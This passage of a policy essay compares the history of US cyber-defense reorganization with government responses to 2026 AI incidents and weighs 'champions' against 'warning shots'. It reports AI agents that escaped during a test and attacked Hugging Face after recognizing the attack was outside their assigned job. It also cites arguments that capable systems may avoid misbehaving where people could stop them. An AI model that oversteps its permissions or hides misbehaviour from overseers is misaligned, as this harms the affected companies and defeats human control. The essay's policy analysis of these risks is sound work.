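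At first the force took a stern tone with the companies, telling them to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Two days before the first meeting, Attorney General Todd Blanche had created a Justice Department task force to coordinate AI cases and work with Clayton's group. The department announced it on November 5. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that it absorbed an AI task force that Blanche's predecessor had announced in January. Its main targets are foreign states, criminal organizations, and people and companies that use AI unlawfully (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*), whereas the incident at Hugging Face was not misuse by outsiders.

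By November 12 the force had changed its approach. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that it had urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, hoping that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's, described this as a shift from threats to incentives. Reuters reported a related plan to let operators of critical infrastructure disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

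In the same month, computer systems failed at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and other organizations. On November 17 an NSA network for classified communication went offline during what the agency called routine maintenance. The administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or hostile, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Separately, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system. The published account does not tie the breach to an AI system, so it is too early to count it among the AI shocks.

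### What the security agencies changed

The events of the summer hardly changed the Defense Department's plans for using AI. On September 23, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, rejected calls for a slowdown, comparing one to "unilateral disarmament". In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. Before GenAI.mil, he said, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI at all. That is very fast adoption for an organization that took about six years to fill 133 cyber teams. A task force to embed technical experts in operational units had started by July 1, before the Hugging Face breach (Collins 2026).

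The department's agreements with AI companies show how it ranked the two goals. In May it announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon would provide AI for its classified networks. It left out Anthropic, which was in a dispute with it over safeguards on military use. According to tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija*, a Croatian news report, the department had labeled Anthropic a risk and barred its own staff and contractors from using the company's models. The dispute was about uses rather than capabilities, but it cannot have made it easier for the military to learn what the Anthropic model that caused the alarm in April could do.

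Congress had tried to slow the department a little with the 2026 defense act, which required a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models and a framework for keeping AI systems secure. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the method is not due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028, while companies release new models many times a year. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, and the most powerful systems may have far fewer.

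Emil Michael is the official in the best position to connect adoption with preparation. His office includes the team that removes barriers to AI, he leads the force's work on incident reporting, and he is by law a member of the steering committee. He could use those roles to make sure that what the companies report about escaped agents changes how the military uses their models. He could also find that the reports slow down the program by which Hegseth measures his department. No public record yet shows what he will do.

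The intelligence agencies changed somewhat more. The NSA helps test new models and has a legal duty to help protect them, and the intelligence director leads the force. Most of this came from earlier work or was voluntary for the companies. None of the announced measures created a new command, service or large budget for preparation. After the breach of October 2008, Gates put the military's network defenses under a new commander in less than three weeks. He was responding to an intruder in his own classified networks, though, whereas Hugging Face is a private company.

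The second test is whether the decision-maker changed his mind, and Trump changed his conduct more than his opinion. After Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed, he brought company leaders to the White House, ordered a study and assigned the subject to a senior official. He still rejected regulation, arguing as before that it would help China. The shocks therefore seem to have forced him to respond without determining how. The midterm elections probably added to the pressure on him to respond, since many voters opposed data centers and feared for their jobs.

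On the first test, proposals for a high-level steering committee, protection of advanced models and testing at the NSA all came before the shocks of 2026. A government-wide system for AI companies to report incidents is harder to trace to any security official discussed here, and it took shape only after the companies had disclosed their incidents late. This system is the best evidence in the AI case for the shock-driven explanation, though it is still a set of draft protocols.

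The steering committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, about two weeks before the force's 120 days end. Congress gave the committee its assignment before any of the year's incidents, while Trump created the force in response to them. The two reports will be the first public evidence of whether either body did more than the law or the president required.

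## What each explanation advises about transformative AI

Much of the advice from the cyber record holds under either explanation, because a finished plan helps both a champion and an official reacting to a crisis. The explanations differ on what to do when nobody with authority is interested. If change depends on champions, the answer is to find or train one, whereas if it depends on shocks, the answer is to prepare for the event that will force whoever is in office to deal with the subject.

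### If champions matter most

The cyber cases suggest putting informed people in posts that come with staff who can do the work, as the NSA's directors had, or with the power to sign the order, as Gates had. Rank and access counted for less. For AI, the closest equivalents to those posts are the NSA director, whose AI Security Center already works on advanced models, and the deputy secretary of defense, who by law co-chairs the steering committee on future AI. An adviser with neither such staff nor the power to sign orders would probably repeat Clarke's experience.

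Britain has tried to combine political advice with technical expertise. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung is both the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models. The government describes its aim as understanding these systems as they develop, "not after the fact". Leung's position resembles McConnell's in 2007 because she briefs the leader and has people who can check the claims. That is a reason to favour the arrangement, but the government's announcement doesn't show that it has changed any decision.

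A champion also needs a specific proposal that a secretary can sign, rather than a general call to take AI seriously. The proposals that succeeded in the cyber cases usually specified who would command what. An AI equivalent would name the office that receives a report of an escaped model, the official who can cut off the model's access to computers, and the agency that helps a company protect a model from theft. Alexander's staff kept their first step small enough for a secretary to order alone. The deputy secretary could likewise give the steering committee a permanent staff, which Congress did not provide.

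Career paths take longer to build. Specialists on loan to McConnell's task force had little reason to stay, and the Army created a cyber branch but kept promotion rules that push technical officers into command. An officer who spends four years testing AI models will need a promotion board that gives credit for those years. The Army's experience suggests that creating an AI specialty will be easier than changing the promotion rules.

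Planning for succession takes less effort. After Wynne left, no one of his rank defended his command, whereas Project Maven survived Work's departure because officers who wanted it were already running it. A champion for AI preparation should therefore recruit an ally in another office early and get the work written into a budget line or a statute. The steering committee's statute is temporary, and its main sponsor is a senator, who can extend the committee but cannot run it.

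The weakness in all this advice is that nobody can reliably pick the champion beforehand. An outsider choosing whom to support in 1998 would very likely have chosen Clarke, who had more access to the president than Minihan and at least as much energy. Anyone who follows the champion-driven account should expect to back several officials and see most of them fail.

### If shocks matter most

The first task here is to write plans before they are needed. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, on early notification and on assistance, within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the lawyers and engineers to draft them, and the gap was obvious because no treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbors. The same agency was available after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but governments agreed only on a nonbinding action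 plan. A capable institution evidently helps most when it has a specific remedy to offer. AI plans will also become outdated quickly. A plan written around the chatbots of 2023 would have contained nothing useful about hundreds of agents dividing up an attack.

Officials can respond only to events they hear about, and companies were slow to disclose several of the 2026 breakouts, so the next task is incident reporting. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, proposes that developers report serious incidents within a fixed period and hand over enough evidence for outsiders to determine how the system behaved, what it was allowed to do and why the safeguards did not stop it. The chief executive of Hugging Face also wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs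 Consequences for Attacks* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force has instead favored limits on companies' liability. Such limits may encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise hide out of fear, but they leave companies to decide what counts as an incident. A duty to report, with some protection for those who comply, would address both problems.

Officials could also agree beforehand on what will trigger action. In October 2008 no rule specified what kind of breach would justify moving network defense, and Gates had to settle it himself. A secretary without a preference might have argued for months. With a written trigger, officials can have that argument at a calmer time, and whoever delivers the classified briefing has less power. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or terminate a model during a "loss-of-control scenario". The head of Hugging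 Face, whose company such a rule might have protected, was ambivalent about that power. The trigger is hard to define, because a low threshold soon makes emergencies routine and a high one may come too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, still leaves open which events would alarm which decision-makers.

The same list includes the question of how researchers might stage controlled scenarios that convince people of the danger. Eligible Receiver offers a partial answer. Its real intrusions into the Pentagon's own computers alarmed the Joint Staff, while its scripted attacks on power grids are mostly forgotten. In an AI version, researchers could release a group of agents into an isolated copy of a command's network, defended by the command's usual staff, and record how long the staff took to notice. Containment would be harder than in 1997, because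 the red team then consisted of people who stopped when the Joint Staff told them to, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

An exercise also needs someone to propose it, get permission for it and report the results to senior officials. Minihan did all three, so even the best tool in the shock-driven account depends on a champion.

### The argument over warning shots

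People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" for an event that reveals the danger of advanced AI but is not an irreversible catastrophe. Some of them see one as the best hope. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately told him the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. The remark is secondhand and anonymous, and it sounds more like despair than a strategy. Eric Schmidt has pointed to a slower precedent, noting that it took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to get a treaty on nuclear tests (Al-Sibai, *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*).

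Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the more careful case for hoping that warning shots come early. Weaker systems are easier to control, and an early incident leaves researchers and governments more time to absorb it. But he doubts that warning shots will be enough, because attention does not guarantee a solution if the technical problem is hard. He also expects fewer of them as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has made the systems safe, because a system that understands its situation has reason not to misbehave where people can stop it. A quiet period could therefore mean either that the problem is solved or that it has become harder to see.

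*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker one. Companies could then blame misuse and offer a smarter model as the remedy. Its example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Even the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory was a good reason to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but as of August 2025 those experiments continued largely unchecked around the world.

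*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists eight conditions for an effective warning shot. The event has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development instead of wanting more, and a workable response has to be ready. Military demonstrations are poor at turning people against development, because a general who watches an AI-guided drone beat ten others will usually want to acquire it. Cyberattacks on infrastructure have a similar effect, since a common response is that defenders need better AI too. Visible disruption also matters more than technical severity. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's control systems, but Americans remember it because they had to queue for gasoline. Attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine made little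 impression outside the security world.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that confusion normally follows a disaster with a disputed cause. People may worry less about a second such event because the story is already familiar.

A formal model reaches an even bleaker result for companies or countries in a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), learning that a disaster would be worse than expected does little to slow the race. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a developer gains *W* by deploying first and safely, gains *S* if its rival does so, and loses *D* if either system causes a disaster. Let *p* be the chance that its own system is safe and *q* the chance that the rival's is. Going first is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*D*, and letting the rival go first is worth *qS* − (1 − *q*)*D*. The advantage of going first is therefore

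*pW* − *qS* + (*p* − *q*)*D*.

When the winner takes nearly everything, *S* is close to zero. If both systems seem equally safe, *D* drops out and a frightening event changes nothing. If each developer thinks its own system is safer, a larger *D* makes both hurry. The paper concludes that a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to lead to rules that change the payoffs, such as legal liability or an agreement to share extraordinary profits. This applies better to rival companies than to a government department, since Gates did not have to win a race against DISA.

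The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a rough check on these explanations. It was sudden, and OpenAI's responsibility was clear, but few members of the public felt its effects. People also drew the lessons they were already inclined to draw. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt 2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti 2026) called for an immediate ban on superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The Defense Department kept deploying AI. Slayton's point about the break-ins of the 1990s, that an event does not by itself show what the remedy should be, applies here too.

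Some people who accept these doubts still think warning shots are worth preparing for. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that if the response could go well or badly, whoever shapes it has a good deal of influence. A reader's reply to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* suggests that companies might slow down or put more effort into safety even if governments do nothing, and the voluntary accord of September 2026 modestly supports this. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Officials who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein used the September 11 attacks as their opportunity, although terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organized the attacks. The invasion also shows that a plan prepared in advance may be a bad one, or may not fit the event that leads to its adoption.

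The cyber record supports waiting, as the doubters advise, but also preparing in the meantime, as their opponents want. Years of intrusions led to no reorganization until someone had a proposal that a secretary could accept.

### Twenty-nine months

Both sets of advice take time to carry out, and AI could advance considerably in that time. Gates ordered his review in May 2008, and the Defense Department declared Cyber Command fully capable 29 months later, in October 2010. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, the length would double a little over seven times in 29 months, making the tasks roughly 150 times as long.

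The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives slightly longer doubling times. Using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, it estimates 4.2 months for software tasks, or 4 months if Anthropic's Mythos Preview is included. For the institute's own cyber tasks, the estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The last column below starts from the 12-hour tasks that Anthropic says an early 2026 model can complete, and converts the result into eight-hour working days.

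| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Doublings in 29 months | Growth | A 12-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Anthropic's rough estimate | 7.3 | about 150 times | about 11 months of work |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 6.2 | about 70 times | about 5 months |
| 7 months | Earlier trend cited by Anthropic | 4.1 | about 18 times | about 5 weeks |
| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 3.6 | about 12 times | nearly 4 weeks |

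Growth on the scale shown in the first row has happened before. Anthropic reports that its models went from handling four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, a 180-fold increase.

The calculation assumes that the trend continues, and AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so tasks of several months are far beyond anything it has measured. The models it tested also had limited computing resources and attacked small test systems without active defenders. Making a task 150 times as long does not make it 150 times as dangerous. However, AISI found that the two newest models exceeded both of its earlier trends.

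Anthropic thinks limits on chips, energy or training methods are unlikely to make AI progress level off, but it has a commercial reason to think so. Even if progress did level off, the agencies would have plenty to do, since Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks, faster than people could fix them.

Twenty-nine months is also only one measure of how long the reorganization took. Gates issued his order on November 12, 2008, nineteen days after the breach was discovered, which is a small part of one doubling. The cyber teams took about five and a half years, from approval in late 2012 to full readiness in mid-2018. At four months per doubling, that is more than sixteen doublings, so many that the forecast would be useless. A secretary can change who reports to whom in an afternoon, but finding and training people takes years. It therefore makes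 sense to start recruiting and training people before a crisis, and to leave until then only the changes that can be made by order.

Some forecasts leave less time than that. Teige's *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that automated AI researchers will surpass the best unaided human teams during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given Congress "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A review begun in December 2026 and run at Gates's pace would end in May 2029. These forecasts may well prove too early, as many have, but a good plan would not depend on that.

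### Where the analogy fails

Gates could place one military organization under another because he commanded both, but no official commands OpenAI or Google. In that respect, the closest precedent is Clarke's effort to protect privately owned power grids and banks, which depended on volunteers and achieved the least of anything in the cyber record. McConnell did better, but he mostly paid government agencies to change, and the AI companies have far more money than his program did. The government has some leverage as a customer, but so far the Defense Department has used it to press for fewer restrictions on military use, as its dispute with Anthropic showed.

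No agency has an obvious claim to transformative AI, either. The NSA won the network attack mission by arguing that it already had the access and the skill. With AI, most of the skill is in the companies, and the Super Intelligence Force draws its members from four parts of the government. This could make the mission easier to assign, because fewer established offices will fight for it. But the successful cyber champions typically came from organizations that had a claim to the mission and a staff, and such people may not emerge if no organization owns the AI mission. The NSA is the most likely owner by default, but its experience is much more relevant to model theft and hacking with AI than to a model that its own developer cannot control.

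That last problem differs most from network warfare. Cody (2026) stresses in *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* that the attacker at Hugging Face was an American company's own models, acting with nobody at a keyboard. According to the Common Dreams piece on Congress, the agents recognized that the attack was outside the job they had been given and went ahead anyway. Alexander wanted an offensive capability partly to deter other states, but here there was no state to deter. The useful measures come earlier, when a developer trains a model, tests it, and limits its permissions. They resemble network maintenance, which Slayton found the military consistently valued less than fighting an enemy. An agency organized around an adversary may neglect problems that don't involve one.

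The analogy between cyber and AI partly holds. Foreign governments want to steal advanced models and will use AI to attack American networks, and the cyber institutions are a reasonable starting point for dealing with both dangers. The risk is that agencies will treat these as the only dangers AI poses.

### The risks of relying on champions

An official who champions a mission usually brings his agency with him, and the agency may keep the mission for its own purposes. The NSA argued in 2004 that whoever can exploit a network can also attack it. That argument extends easily to AI, where it would mean that whoever tests a model's hacking skill should also use it. Combining the two roles has an advantage, since a mission without a strong host tends to disappear, as FIDNet did, but the arrangement can be hard to undo, as the supposedly temporary dual-hat showed. An agency that uses AI models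 in its operations should not be the only judge of whether they are safe, and a separate evaluator is much easier to set up at the start.

Involving the NSA brings secrecy, since the agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as most advanced. There are good reasons to hide the questions, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn what works. There is less reason to hide who decides or what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. The secrecy around McConnell's directive delayed public debate over its privacy safeguards and the NSA's role. AISI has shown that a government body can publish alarming results about hacking along with the weaknesses of its method.

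Critics also suspect champions of exaggerating, a charge McConnell faced after he returned to consulting. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* points out that Schmidt was warning about AI while promoting his own AI defense company. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, made a broader complaint about talk of superintelligence in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). People with a stake in the answer can still be right, and those who know most about a new technology generally work with it. Schmidt has also argued against his apparent interest, warning with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks that a crash program for superintelligence could backfire (Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’ for superintelligent AI*). The best protection is for someone with nothing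 to sell to make the measurements and publish them before the champion needs them.

The hardest danger to avoid is that military uses crowd out safety. The Army's cyber officers won their own branch by resembling the infantry, and an AI champion in the Pentagon would be tempted to do something similar, because commanders want tools that help them win. The counterargument is that adoption funds expertise, and commanders are more likely to stop using a tool when the official telling them to stop has already given them useful software. That could be true of Emil Michael, but no cyber champion in this history gained standing by restraining his own side's weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute gives some reassurance. It changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025 and still published a test of whether models can copy themselves without human help, though unlike the Pentagon it has no forces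 to equip.
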